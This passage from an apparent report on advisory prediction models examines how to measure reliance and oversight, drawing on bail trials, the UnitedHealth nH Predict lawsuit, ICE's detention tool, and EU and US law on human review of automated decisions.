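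Once overrides based on a fact have a good record, the hospital can add that fact to the model's inputs, so doctors no longer have to override the advice because of it. If overrides based on a fact turn out badly, the hospital should remove it from the form's list and tell the doctors who relied on it why. The form still needs a blank line, because the next broken-leg case may involve a fact that nobody has thought to list.

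## Testing whether the model improves decisions

To find out whether patients do better with a model, a hospital has to compare decisions made with the model to decisions made without it. A record of overrides can show whether doctors depart from the model for good reasons, but not whether using it helps patients. Accuracy, trust and agreement are easier to measure, but they can't replace the comparison either.

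### Accuracy, trust and agreement

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review research on risk scores in criminal courts and separate three questions: how well a tool predicts, whether it predicts better than a judge, and what happens when a judge receives its advice. A good result on one question doesn't guarantee a good result on the next, because a judge may ignore an accurate score or already know the information it provides. In Utrecht, physicians who saw predicted risks gave far more preventive treatment, but their patients felt sick about as often as before.

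Trust is an attitude, and it can differ from how people actually rely on a system. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that someone may distrust a system and still have to use it, or trust it only because it usually agrees with them. A questionnaire that finds high trust among doctors therefore doesn't show that they use the software well.

Agreement with the software has a similar weakness as a measure. A doctor who accepts 90% of the advice may be checking each recommendation and finding most of them right, or she may have stopped checking. She might also have made many of the same decisions without the software.

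### Sorting decisions by first answer and advice

Researchers often ask people for an answer, show them a model's advice, and then ask for a final answer. The table shows invented results for 1,000 ward patients, where each decision about whether to transfer a patient is either right or wrong.

| Doctor's first answer | Software's advice | Patients | Final answer right | Final answer wrong | Usual name for the error |
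|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 540 | 540 | 0 | None |
| Wrong | Right | 220 | 164 | 56 | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | 180 | 64 | 116 | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | 60 | 0 | 60 | None |

When the doctor's own answer was wrong and the software's advice was right, she accepted the advice in 75% of cases (164/220). She kept her own answer in only 36% of the cases where it was right and the advice was wrong (64/180). These two percentages are more informative than her overall rate of agreement with the software, which doesn't distinguish advice that corrected her errors from advice that caused them.

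The method cannot show whether she relied on the software in the 600 cases where her first answer and the advice agreed, because she had no reason to change her mind. For the 60 patients whom both got wrong, the advice may have done harm by making her more confident in a mistake. If she would have corrected 15 of these errors on a second look without advice, the software caused 15 wrong decisions that count as neither over-reliance nor under-reliance. Researchers could measure this with a comparison group that takes a second look without advice.

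Asking people for a first answer before showing them the advice can also change how they use it, as the experiments on cognitive forcing found. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies with objective measures of appropriate reliance. Twenty used this sequence and 20 tested novices, so the results may not carry over to an experienced doctor who sees the recommendation as soon as she opens the patient's record.

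### Comparison with a rational user

The term "over-reliance" suggests that the doctor should have rejected the advice in all 116 of those cases, but she may have had no way of knowing it was wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares people with an imaginary rational user, who sees the same case, the person's first answer and the advice, and knows how often each answer is right in cases of that kind. This user picks whichever answer is more likely to be right.

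Suppose the 400 disagreements in the table are split equally between patients with complete records and patients with missing test results. The software is right for 160 of the 200 patients with complete records but only 60 of those with missing results, where the doctor is right for the other 140. The rational user follows the software when the record is complete and the doctor when results are missing. The real doctor follows the software for 160 patients with complete records and 120 with missing results, and within each group her choices about when to follow it are no better than chance.

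| Who decides | Right decisions out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 720 |
| Software alone | 760 |
| Doctor with the software | 768 |
| Rational user who has to follow the software as often as the doctor does | 808 |
| Rational user | 840 |

Guo and colleagues define the level of reliance as the share of disagreements in which a person follows the advice. It is 70% for the doctor (280/400) and 50% for the rational user, so the doctor relies on the software too much. To find out how many right decisions are lost this way, they calculate the best result anyone could get while following the advice in 70% of disagreements. That person would follow it for all 200 patients with complete records and for 80 of the others, and would make 808 right decisions.

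The most that anyone could gain from combining the two sources is 840 − 760 = 80 decisions, where 760 is the better of the doctor and the software alone. As shares of that possible gain, the doctor's two losses are

reliance loss = (840 − 808) / 80 = 0.40

discrimination loss = (808 − 768) / 80 = 0.50

The remaining 0.10 is the part of the gain she achieved. Discrimination loss comes from following the advice for the wrong patients. The split resembles signal detection theory's distinction between sensitivity and criterion, but it measures both losses by the correct decisions lost.

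Even the rational user accepts wrong advice for 40 patients with complete records and rejects correct advice for 60 patients with missing results. By the earlier table's categories, these would be 100 reliance errors.

A general warning to follow the software less often wouldn't recover the reliance loss. If the doctor cut her reliance to 50% and still chose the same mix of patients, she would make about 754 right decisions instead of 768. The hospital would do better to show her which results are missing.

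Guo and colleagues applied their method to three published experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. People with the AI's help did better than either did alone, but adding explanations didn't improve their performance further, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that people relied on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed the AI too often, but found that this hurt their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from following the AI on the wrong questions.

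In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even a rational user would have gained little by combining their judgments with the AI's. No explanation could have made the combination much better than the AI alone. Researchers who calculate the possible gain first can avoid testing a remedy that could help very little.

The method's weak point is that researchers have to estimate the rational user's score. If every case is different, an analyst who knows the outcomes can always pick the right answer, so the estimate is an upper limit that overstates the possible gain. The main results for all three experiments rest on such an upper limit, though Guo and colleagues report that grouping similar cases led to the same conclusions. The method also doesn't remove the blind spot, because it defines reliance only where the first answer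 and the advice differ.

### A randomized trial with a bail judge

An experiment with a scripted task can show how people use advice, but not what happens once a court or hospital adopts a tool. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) argues that randomized trials give the strongest evidence of what happens after adoption, because a prediction affects outcomes through the actions people take in response.

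Dane County, Wisconsin, ran such a trial from 2017 to 2019. A court clerk numbered each case as it arrived, and the judge saw a risk score only if the number was even. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the design and the first results. The scores came from the Public Safety Assessment, which uses a defendant's age and criminal history to score the risks of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A local formula then recommends either a signature bond (a signed promise to return) or cash bail. The judge also had a police officer's account of the incident and sometimes heard from the lawyers.

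*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) covers 1,891 people at their first arrest in the study and counts two kinds of error. The judge can give a signature bond to someone who then misbehaves, or require cash bail from someone who would have behaved well without it. Nobody can observe the second kind in any individual case. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and Angelova and colleagues faced it with detained defendants.

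Randomization solves it for a comparison of the judge with and without the score. The table uses the early counts for new crimes.

| | Without the score (943 cases) | With the score (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new crime | 22.4% | 21.3% |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 52.4% | 53.1% |
| Cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Because assignment was random, about the same share of both groups would commit no new crime if released on a signature bond. Suppose that share is 70%. Then 17.6% of the first group got cash bail needlessly (70 − 52.4), compared with 16.9% of the second (70 − 53.1), a fall of 0.7 percentage points. If the share were 75%, both figures would rise by five points and the difference would still be 0.7. The researchers can therefore calculate the change in needless bail decisions without knowing how many there were. New crimes after a signature bond also fell by 1.1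 points, so errors fell by about 1.7 points in total.

A difference that small could easily be due to chance, since the margin of error on these raw counts is roughly seven points either way. Ben-Michael and colleagues used slightly updated data, adjusted for differences between defendants, and found no significant change in the judge's errors for missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. But the judge agreed with the recommendation more often after seeing it, in about 75% of cases instead of 70%, so a court that measured only agreement would have concluded that the score was helping.

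The trial is good evidence against a large improvement, but it can't exclude a moderate one. Its results are interim and cover only the first year of cases in one county. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the same trial to simulate judges who respond to the score in other ways, since the estimated effect depends partly on which judges hear the cases.

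### The algorithms alone

The algorithm never decided a case alone in Dane County, but the researchers could calculate what it would have recommended in every case. When the judge gave a signature bond and the algorithm favoured cash bail, the defendant's behaviour showed which was right. But in 89 of the 943 cases without the score, the judge required cash bail and the algorithm would have given a signature bond. The researchers could not observe how these defendants would have behaved on a signature bond, so the algorithm might have been right about all 89 or none. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore calculated the best and worst possible results for the algorithm and compared that range with the judge's results.

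Even so, the algorithm clearly led to more needless cash bail, especially for non-white defendants. For violent crime, it also made significantly more errors overall. Whether the judge or the algorithm is preferable depends on how bad each kind of error is. When the outcome was missing court, the data favoured the judge if a needless bail decision was at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed court date. For violent crime, they favoured the judge even if a needless bail decision was only 0.35 times as bad as a violent crime. The data never clearly favoured the algorithm, and for many ratios they favoured neither.

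The researchers also asked Llama 3, an open language model, to decide each case from the facts behind the score. It too recommended more needless cash bail than the judge imposed. Llama 3 is now old and was not given the police account or the lawyers' arguments, so the result is weak evidence of how newer models with fuller information would perform.

These findings seem to conflict with the study by Angelova and colleagues, in which most bail judges did worse than an algorithm. That study compared judges and the algorithm at the same release rate, so it tested how well each ranked defendants. In the Dane County cases that the judge decided without the score, the algorithm recommended cash bail in 36% and the judge required it in 25%. A stricter cutoff leads to more needless bail even if the ranking is good. Part of the algorithm's poor result may therefore come from the local formula that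 turns scores into recommendations, which officials could change.

### More lenient decisions in Utah

The same score had a clearer effect on decisions in a second trial. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes 9,855 cases in four Utah counties, where judges decided on bail from written files without a hearing. Judges released about 18% of defendants without cash bail when they didn't have the score, and about 24% when they did.

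The method from Dane County can be applied roughly to Utah's published percentages. For every 100 cases, the score led to about 4.5 more releases without a new arrest or citation within two years, and about 0.8 more releases with one. Decisions therefore improved if a new offence is as bad as needless cash bail, but got worse if it is more than about five times as bad. About one in six of the extra releases were followed by a new arrest or citation, compared with one in eight of the releases that judges made without the score, as would be expected if the score had simply made judges more lenient. These figures are unadjusted, so they are only a first indication.

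The paper's main argument is that counting errors this way is incomplete. Suppose two defendants each have a 30% risk of a new arrest if released, and cash bail would lower the first defendant's risk to 10% but leave the second's at 30%. Both get the same risk score, but the court has a reason to impose bail only on the first. The Dane County method has the same gap, because it counts cash bail as correct for anyone who would offend on a signature bond, including people who would also offend on cash bail. To judge decisions by what bail prevents, researchers must estimate what would happen under each option, which requires stronger assumptions than a trial of the score can justify by itself.

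### Other evidence from courts

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have so far had "at most modest effects" on bail and sentencing. They cite a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies in which courts that adopted such tools locked up fewer people (odds ratio 0.63) and saw slightly less reoffending (odds ratio 0.85). More than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias, since most compared a court before and after it adopted a tool, and other policies may have changed over the same period.

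The reviewers also find little sign that judges follow the tools blindly. Judges often override them, and in Virginia the influence of sentencing recommendations faded over time. This fits the results from Dane County better than those from Kentucky, where the recommendations clearly made judges more lenient. Kentucky's judges had to give a reason for declining a recommendation, so the size of the effect may depend more on such rules than on the score. The reviewers didn't search the literature exhaustively, and nearly all the evidence is from the United States.

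### Predictions that change their own test data

Once people act on a model's predictions, the outcomes no longer show what would have happened without it. The ward model correctly gives 20 of 100 patients a 20% risk and the other 80 a 5% risk. Under usual care, its C-statistic is 0.66. The hospital then starts transferring the high-risk patients to intensive care, which lowers their risk to 5%. Both groups now deteriorate equally often, so the C-statistic falls to 0.5, the same as guessing, and the 20% prediction looks four times too high. A manager who watched only these measures might switch off a model that had prevented three deteriorations in every 100 patients. If an engineer retrained the model on the new records, it would give the high-risk patients a 5% risk, even though their risk is that low only because they are transferred.

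A harmful model can look better after it comes into use. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a cancer centre that wants to spare dying patients the side effects of radiotherapy. The centre predicts who will survive six months and treats only the patients most likely to do so. Patients with fast-growing tumours are less likely to survive that long, so they lose the treatment, even though their tumours respond better to radiation.

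With invented numbers, suppose the centre has 100 patients with each kind of tumour and used to treat them all.

| | Before the model | After the model |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumour: treated, survive six months | Yes, 70% | Yes, 70% |
| Fast-growing tumour: treated, survive six months | Yes, 50% | No, 30% |
| C-statistic | 0.60 | 0.70 |

When the centre withholds treatment from patients with fast-growing tumours because of the model's predictions, twenty more patients die within six months. The prediction is self-fulfilling because withholding treatment causes these extra deaths, yet the model now separates survivors from non-survivors better than before. A calibration check would show a change, since the model predicted 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 30% survived. But if the centre then updated the model to predict 30%, the case against treating those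 patients would look even stronger.

The centre can interpret a change in the C-statistic only if it knows whom it treated before and whether the model directs treatment towards patients with good or bad prospects. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what the change means for each combination, assuming that the centre previously treated everyone or no one and that the model adds a single yes-or-no fact. The pattern is less certain in more realistic settings.

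They also prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after it comes into use, the decisions based on it haven't changed the predicted outcome. They go too far in concluding that such a model is useless for decisions. If radiotherapy did nothing for patients with fast-growing tumours, using the model to withhold it would spare them the side effects, as the centre wanted, without changing their survival or the model's calibration.

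The best test, according to van Amsterdam and colleagues, is a trial that randomly assigns care-givers to work with or without the model and compares their patients' outcomes. A hospital that can't run such a trial should at least track whom it treats and what happens to them. Comparing outcomes before and after the model is introduced is a weaker test, for the same reason as in the courts.

### Forecasts that determine the action

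The same gap in the evidence makes it hard to reward honest forecasts. Suppose a hospital asks an expert how likely a patient is to recover under treatment A and under treatment B, and always uses the treatment with the higher forecast. It then penalizes her by the squared error of her forecast for that treatment. When a forecast doesn't affect what happens, this penalty is lowest on average if she reports what she believes. Economists call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper.

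The expert believes the chance of recovery is 50% under A and 10% under B. If she reports this, the hospital uses A and her average penalty is 0.25. If she instead claims that A has only a 5% chance, the hospital uses B and her average penalty is 0.09. She does better by lying, while the patient's chance of recovery falls from 50% to 10%.

No other scoring rule fully solves the problem, because none can make honesty about both treatments strictly best for her when the hospital uses only one. If she reports 50% for A, the hospital will use A whether she reports 10% or 30% for B, so nobody ever tests her forecast for B. Paying her whenever the patient recovers would give her a reason to recommend the better treatment, but no reason to report either probability correctly.

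*Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) cites a 2011 theorem by Chen and colleagues about decision markets, in which traders forecast the result of each option and the forecasts guide the choice. Such a market can be strictly proper only if the choice is random and every option has some chance of being chosen. The hospital could use the treatment with the higher forecast 95% of the time and the other one 5% of the time, and divide the expert's penalty by the probability it had of choosing the treatment it used. Her average penalty is then the sum of the ordinary penalties for both forecasts. That sum is 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34 if she is honest and 0.45 + 0.09 = 0.54 if she lies about A.

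*Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) notes that the random rule can come close to always choosing the option with the best forecast. But a 5% chance of the other treatment still means that one patient in 20 gets the treatment that looks worse, and the forecaster's penalty for that patient is 20 times the usual size. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) suggests asking for forecasts of something related that can be observed whichever option is chosen. The choice then doesn't have to be random, provided that a good enough substitute exists. The creditworthiness paper describes another exception, in which forecasters report at the same time without seeing each other's answers, so none of them can be sure which option will be chosen.

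A hospital that always transfers patients with a predicted risk above 10% to intensive care never learns what would have happened to them on the ward. To find out, it could choose at random for patients close to the threshold. Suppose the loss is 1 for an unnecessary transfer and 9 for keeping a patient on the ward who needed intensive care. The wrong choice for a patient at 8% or 12% then raises the expected loss by only 0.2, compared with 3 for keeping a patient at 40% on the ward. The hospital would learn how much intensive care helps patients near the threshold, but nothing directly about patients at much higher risk, because no doctor would leave them on the ward at random.

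## How organisations and the law treat advisory models

A trial tests a model under the hospital's rules at the time. Managers can later make the model's advice nearly binding without changing the software or the written policy, for example by ranking doctors on how often they accept it.

Fear of blame can have the same effect, as it may have among Kentucky's judges, and so can a heavy workload. Suppose an insurance reviewer works 480 minutes a day. Accepting the software's advice takes her one minute, but declining it takes ten because she has to read the file and write down a reason.

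| Cases per day | Most she can decline | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 40 | 33% |
| 240 | 26 | 11% |
| 400 | 8 | 2% |
| 480 | 0 | 0% |

Nobody has told her to follow the advice, but with 480 cases a day she can't finish her work any other way.

### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

In a lawsuit against the American insurer UnitedHealth, customers describe a tool called nH Predict as the real decision-maker, while the company describes it as a guide. The customers had Medicare Advantage plans, a private alternative to the government's health insurance for older people. The plans cover care after a serious illness or injury, such as a stay in a nursing facility. nH Predict, which comes from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth, compares a patient with similar past patients to estimate how much care the patient will need. Ending payment when the estimated days run out is a decision separate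 from that prediction.

The first plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle in 2022 at age 91. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, a newsletter article critical of the insurer, UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation. His family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

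The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of physicians and threatened to dismiss employees who didn't follow it. The newsletter also reports that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the projected days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline.

Such a target could make the estimates binding even if staff were free to depart from any one of them. Suppose a coordinator has 50 patients, each with a projected stay of 20 days, and the target allows her to exceed the total of 1,000 days by ten. If one patient needs 15 extra days, she has to shorten another patient's stay or miss the target.

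UnitedHealth Group denies the allegations, most recently in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026). The Becker's article *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* quotes a spokesperson for Optum, another part of the group, as saying that the tool helps inform families and care providers about what a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow government criteria and the terms of the patient's plan.

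The complaint in the case says that about 90% of denials were reversed when patients appealed, which many reports describe as a 90% error rate for nH Predict. It also says that only about 0.2% of patients appealed, so of every 10,000 denials, about 20 would be appealed and 18 reversed. The reversal rate doesn't show how many of the other 9,980 were wrong. People with strong cases were probably more likely to appeal, so the share of wrong denials could be far below 90%. An independent review of a random sample of denials would give a better estimate.

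The US District Court for the District of Minnesota has not decided whether the allegations are true. In the *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), the judge assumed they were, as the rules require at that stage, and asked whether the plaintiffs had a legal claim. He dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare rules override the state laws behind them. The dismissals were not a finding that UnitedHealth had used the tool reasonably.

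The other two claims survived because UnitedHealth had written in its plan documents that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" make decisions about care. The court can therefore decide whether UnitedHealth kept that promise without judging whether its coverage standards were reasonable. The case is now about who made the decisions, and a physician's name on a denial may not be enough to show that a physician made it if the physician had no real choice.

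A second ruling, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), again left open whether UnitedHealth used nH Predict to make coverage decisions. But it ordered the company to hand over evidence that could help answer the question, including documents about whether the company designed the tool to replace physicians' judgement, how much money it expected to save, and how an internal board oversaw the tool. UnitedHealth also has to disclose how naviHealth evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who made recommendations about care. It doesn't have to disclose the source code, which would show how the tool calculates its estimates but not what happens to employees who ignore them.

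The order also cites a 2024 US Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase supports the plaintiffs' account, but it doesn't show how much was due to the tool rather than to other changes that came with naviHealth.

As of September 2026, the court had not decided whether the plaintiffs could sue on behalf of other customers. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for them to ask, and said the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. Those dates may move because, on 1 September, the same judge gave the plaintiffs' experts another month and asked both sides to propose changes to the remaining deadlines (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Scheduling Order*, 2026).

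### The immigration detention tool

Officials can also change what a tool can recommend. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses a risk tool to help officers decide whether to detain people while their immigration cases continue. According to *Punishing with Impunity*, the government adopted the tool in 2012 to reduce detention by limiting it to people who might flee or be dangerous. Later changes reversed that purpose. The Intercept (2020) reports that in 2015 officials removed the tool's option to recommend release on bond, and in 2017 they also removed its option to recommend release.

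ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'* quotes the Department of Homeland Security as saying it made the second change to match an executive order on immigration enforcement. The order called for an end to releasing people while their cases were pending. The department therefore made the change to carry out a political decision, not in response to new evidence about risk.

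Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, uses the suddenness of the 2017 change to estimate its effect. Before the change, the tool could recommend detention or release, or refer the case to a supervisor. Afterwards, it never recommended release, although officers could still release people. Releases fell from about 10% of decisions to about 5%.

Hausman attributes the fall to the missing recommendation. The executive order may also have made officers stricter, but President Trump signed it before the tool changed, so the order alone doesn't easily explain a fall that coincided with the change.

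Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who released someone against the tool's advice. Officers who expect to be overruled have less reason to attempt such a release. Even before 2017, officers rejected well over half of the tool's recommendations to release but almost none of its recommendations to detain.

Overrides may also have influenced later versions of the tool. *The Human Factor* finds that the scoring rules became more punitive after periods when officers' rates of disagreement with low-risk and high-risk classifications differed more. A hospital that learns from its doctors' overrides would first check whether the overrides were right. If officials skip that check, they can build the staff's existing preferences into the tool and present them as an assessment of risk.

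### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision.

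Guidelines from the EU's data-protection authorities require meaningful human involvement by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. They are meant to stop organisations from avoiding the rules on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee approve every output, which the word "solely" seems to allow.

The EU Court of Justice dealt with a harder version of the problem in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment (case C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA about her score. SCHUFA explained in general terms how it calculated scores but kept the details secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision.

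The Court held that calculating the score can itself be an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court had reported that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the person could ask the bank for an explanation, but the bank wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA would have no duty to explain a decision it hadn't made.

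This test depends on how lenders use the score, so SCHUFA can't avoid it by calling the score advisory. But the Court did not specify how strong the influence has to be. A high rate of agreement between scores and decisions isn't conclusive, because a bank that checked every applicant's finances itself might refuse most of the same people. A better test would compare similar applicants on either side of a score cutoff. If a bank refused 95% of those just below it and 30% of those just above, the score would clearly be driving its decisions. Kentucky's judges also responded to a cutoff, but much less strongly. No court has adopted this test, and it would work only where lenders use a cutoff.

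### Risk scores in sentencing

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered a similar question about criminal sentencing. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing from a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. A commercial tool called COMPAS rated him at high risk of reoffending, and the trial judge mentioned this when ruling out probation. Loomis argued that the sentence violated his right to due process, partly because the tool's maker kept the formula secret, so he couldn't challenge its accuracy.

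The court upheld the sentence but limited the use of such scores. A judge may consider a score, but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. The score also may not be the determining factor in whether the person can be supervised safely in the community. The judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Reports containing the scores must warn judges about their limitations, including the secrecy of the formula and concerns that the tool overstates the risk posed by minority defendants.

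The court in *Loomis* considered whether the decision could stand without the score, whereas the court in SCHUFA considered how strongly users rely on one. The trial judge said he would have given Loomis the same sentence without it. He may have been right, but people can't reliably tell what influenced them, and a judge who has seen a high score can usually find other reasons for a severe sentence.

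A score can also change some decisions without being decisive in most cases. In the Dane County bail trial, seeing the algorithm's recommendation seems to have changed about five in every 100 of the judge's decisions, but nobody could tell which five from the judge's reasons. All the judges in a court system could therefore follow *Loomis* as they understand it, and some people could still go to prison because of their scores.

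### The AI Act's duty of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, particularly when the system provides information or recommendations for human decisions. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

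Calling a system advisory doesn't automatically exempt it from the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. The Act lists high-risk uses, such as credit scoring and some health-insurance decisions. Article 6 lets a developer claim an exemption if the system poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it doesn't materially influence the decision. But the exemption never applies to a listed system that profiles people, so a typical credit-scoring system wouldn't qualify.

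The oversight duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses, but an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

### Whether people can provide the oversight

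Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, argues that rules of this kind assume people have abilities they have not shown. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies and compared the tasks they assign to human overseers with the evidence on how people use algorithms. People often can't tell when an algorithm is wrong, and explanations don't reliably help them.

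Green's second objection is that ineffective oversight may be worse than admitting there is none. Officials may approve a faulty algorithm because they expect a caseworker to catch its mistakes. When she doesn't, the agency and the developer can blame her, even though she had no realistic chance of catching them. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan before the agency adopted it.

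The experiments on automation bias support his first point. Article 14 partly responds to it by requiring that a system's design help the overseer, rather than relying only on her caution. But people who are aware of automation bias may still be unable to resist it. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had learned to evaluate AI output critically and still did much worse when the advice contained errors.

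Defenders of human review can reply that it has purposes besides accuracy. Someone who is refused a loan or loses a place in a nursing facility may want to point out a fact the model lacks, and needs to reach a person who can reverse the decision. A court can also require a named official to give reasons. The GDPR reflects this by listing the right to human intervention alongside the right to contest a decision. These purposes might justify human review even if it made decisions slightly less accurate on average.

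The reply supports appeals more than it supports having an employee approve every output. In an appeal, the reviewer hears from the person affected and may learn something new. An employee who routinely approves outputs usually sees only what the system shows her. If the complaint against UnitedHealth is accurate, appeals often succeeded but helped very few patients, because so few appealed. The plaintiffs also allege that UnitedHealth sometimes issued a new denial as soon as a patient won, which would make a right to human review of little use to sick people who had to keep appealing.

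Accountability also depends on the official having a real choice. If an employer disciplines a reviewer for departing from the software's advice, holding her responsible for the software's mistakes is unfair and obscures the role of the people who set the rule. Green's demand for evidence is therefore reasonable even if one values human review for its own sake. The evidence would have to show that reviewers can change decisions and that the people affected can reach them, as well as how many errors reviewers catch.

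### What an auditor can check

An auditor can start with override rates, but should count each direction separately. Suppose an insurer's software recommends 1,000 approvals and 1,000 denials, and staff override 300 of the approvals but only two of the denials. An auditor who saw only the overall override rate of about 15% might conclude that staff judge cases independently, when in fact they almost always follow advice to deny. The immigration tool had a similar imbalance. A low override rate may just mean that the advice is good. To find out, the auditor could add test cases in which the file clearly contradicts the advice, and see how often staff notice.

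Computer logs can show how long staff spend on each case. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, a separate lawsuit alleges that a system at the insurer Cigna let doctors deny claims in batches at a rate of about one a second. Nobody can read a medical file in a second. Less extreme times are harder to interpret, because some cases are simple. The auditor should time a careful reading of a sample of files, compare that with the logs, and check whether staff take longer over complicated cases.

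Penalties for departing from the advice may not appear in the official policy. An auditor should look at performance targets, bonuses, disciplinary records and how often supervisors reverse overrides, much as the plaintiffs are doing in the UnitedHealth case. The auditor could also compare how the organisation treated employees who made mistakes by following the advice with how it treated those who made equally serious mistakes by rejecting it. If only the second group faced an investigation, staff will have learned that following the advice is safer for them.

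Finally, the auditor should check whether reviewers can see the evidence behind an output and whether they open it before deciding. A loan officer who sees only a credit score can't tell that it is based partly on someone else's unpaid debt. The applicant might recognise the mistake immediately, but only if the lender or the scoring company shows her the information behind the score.
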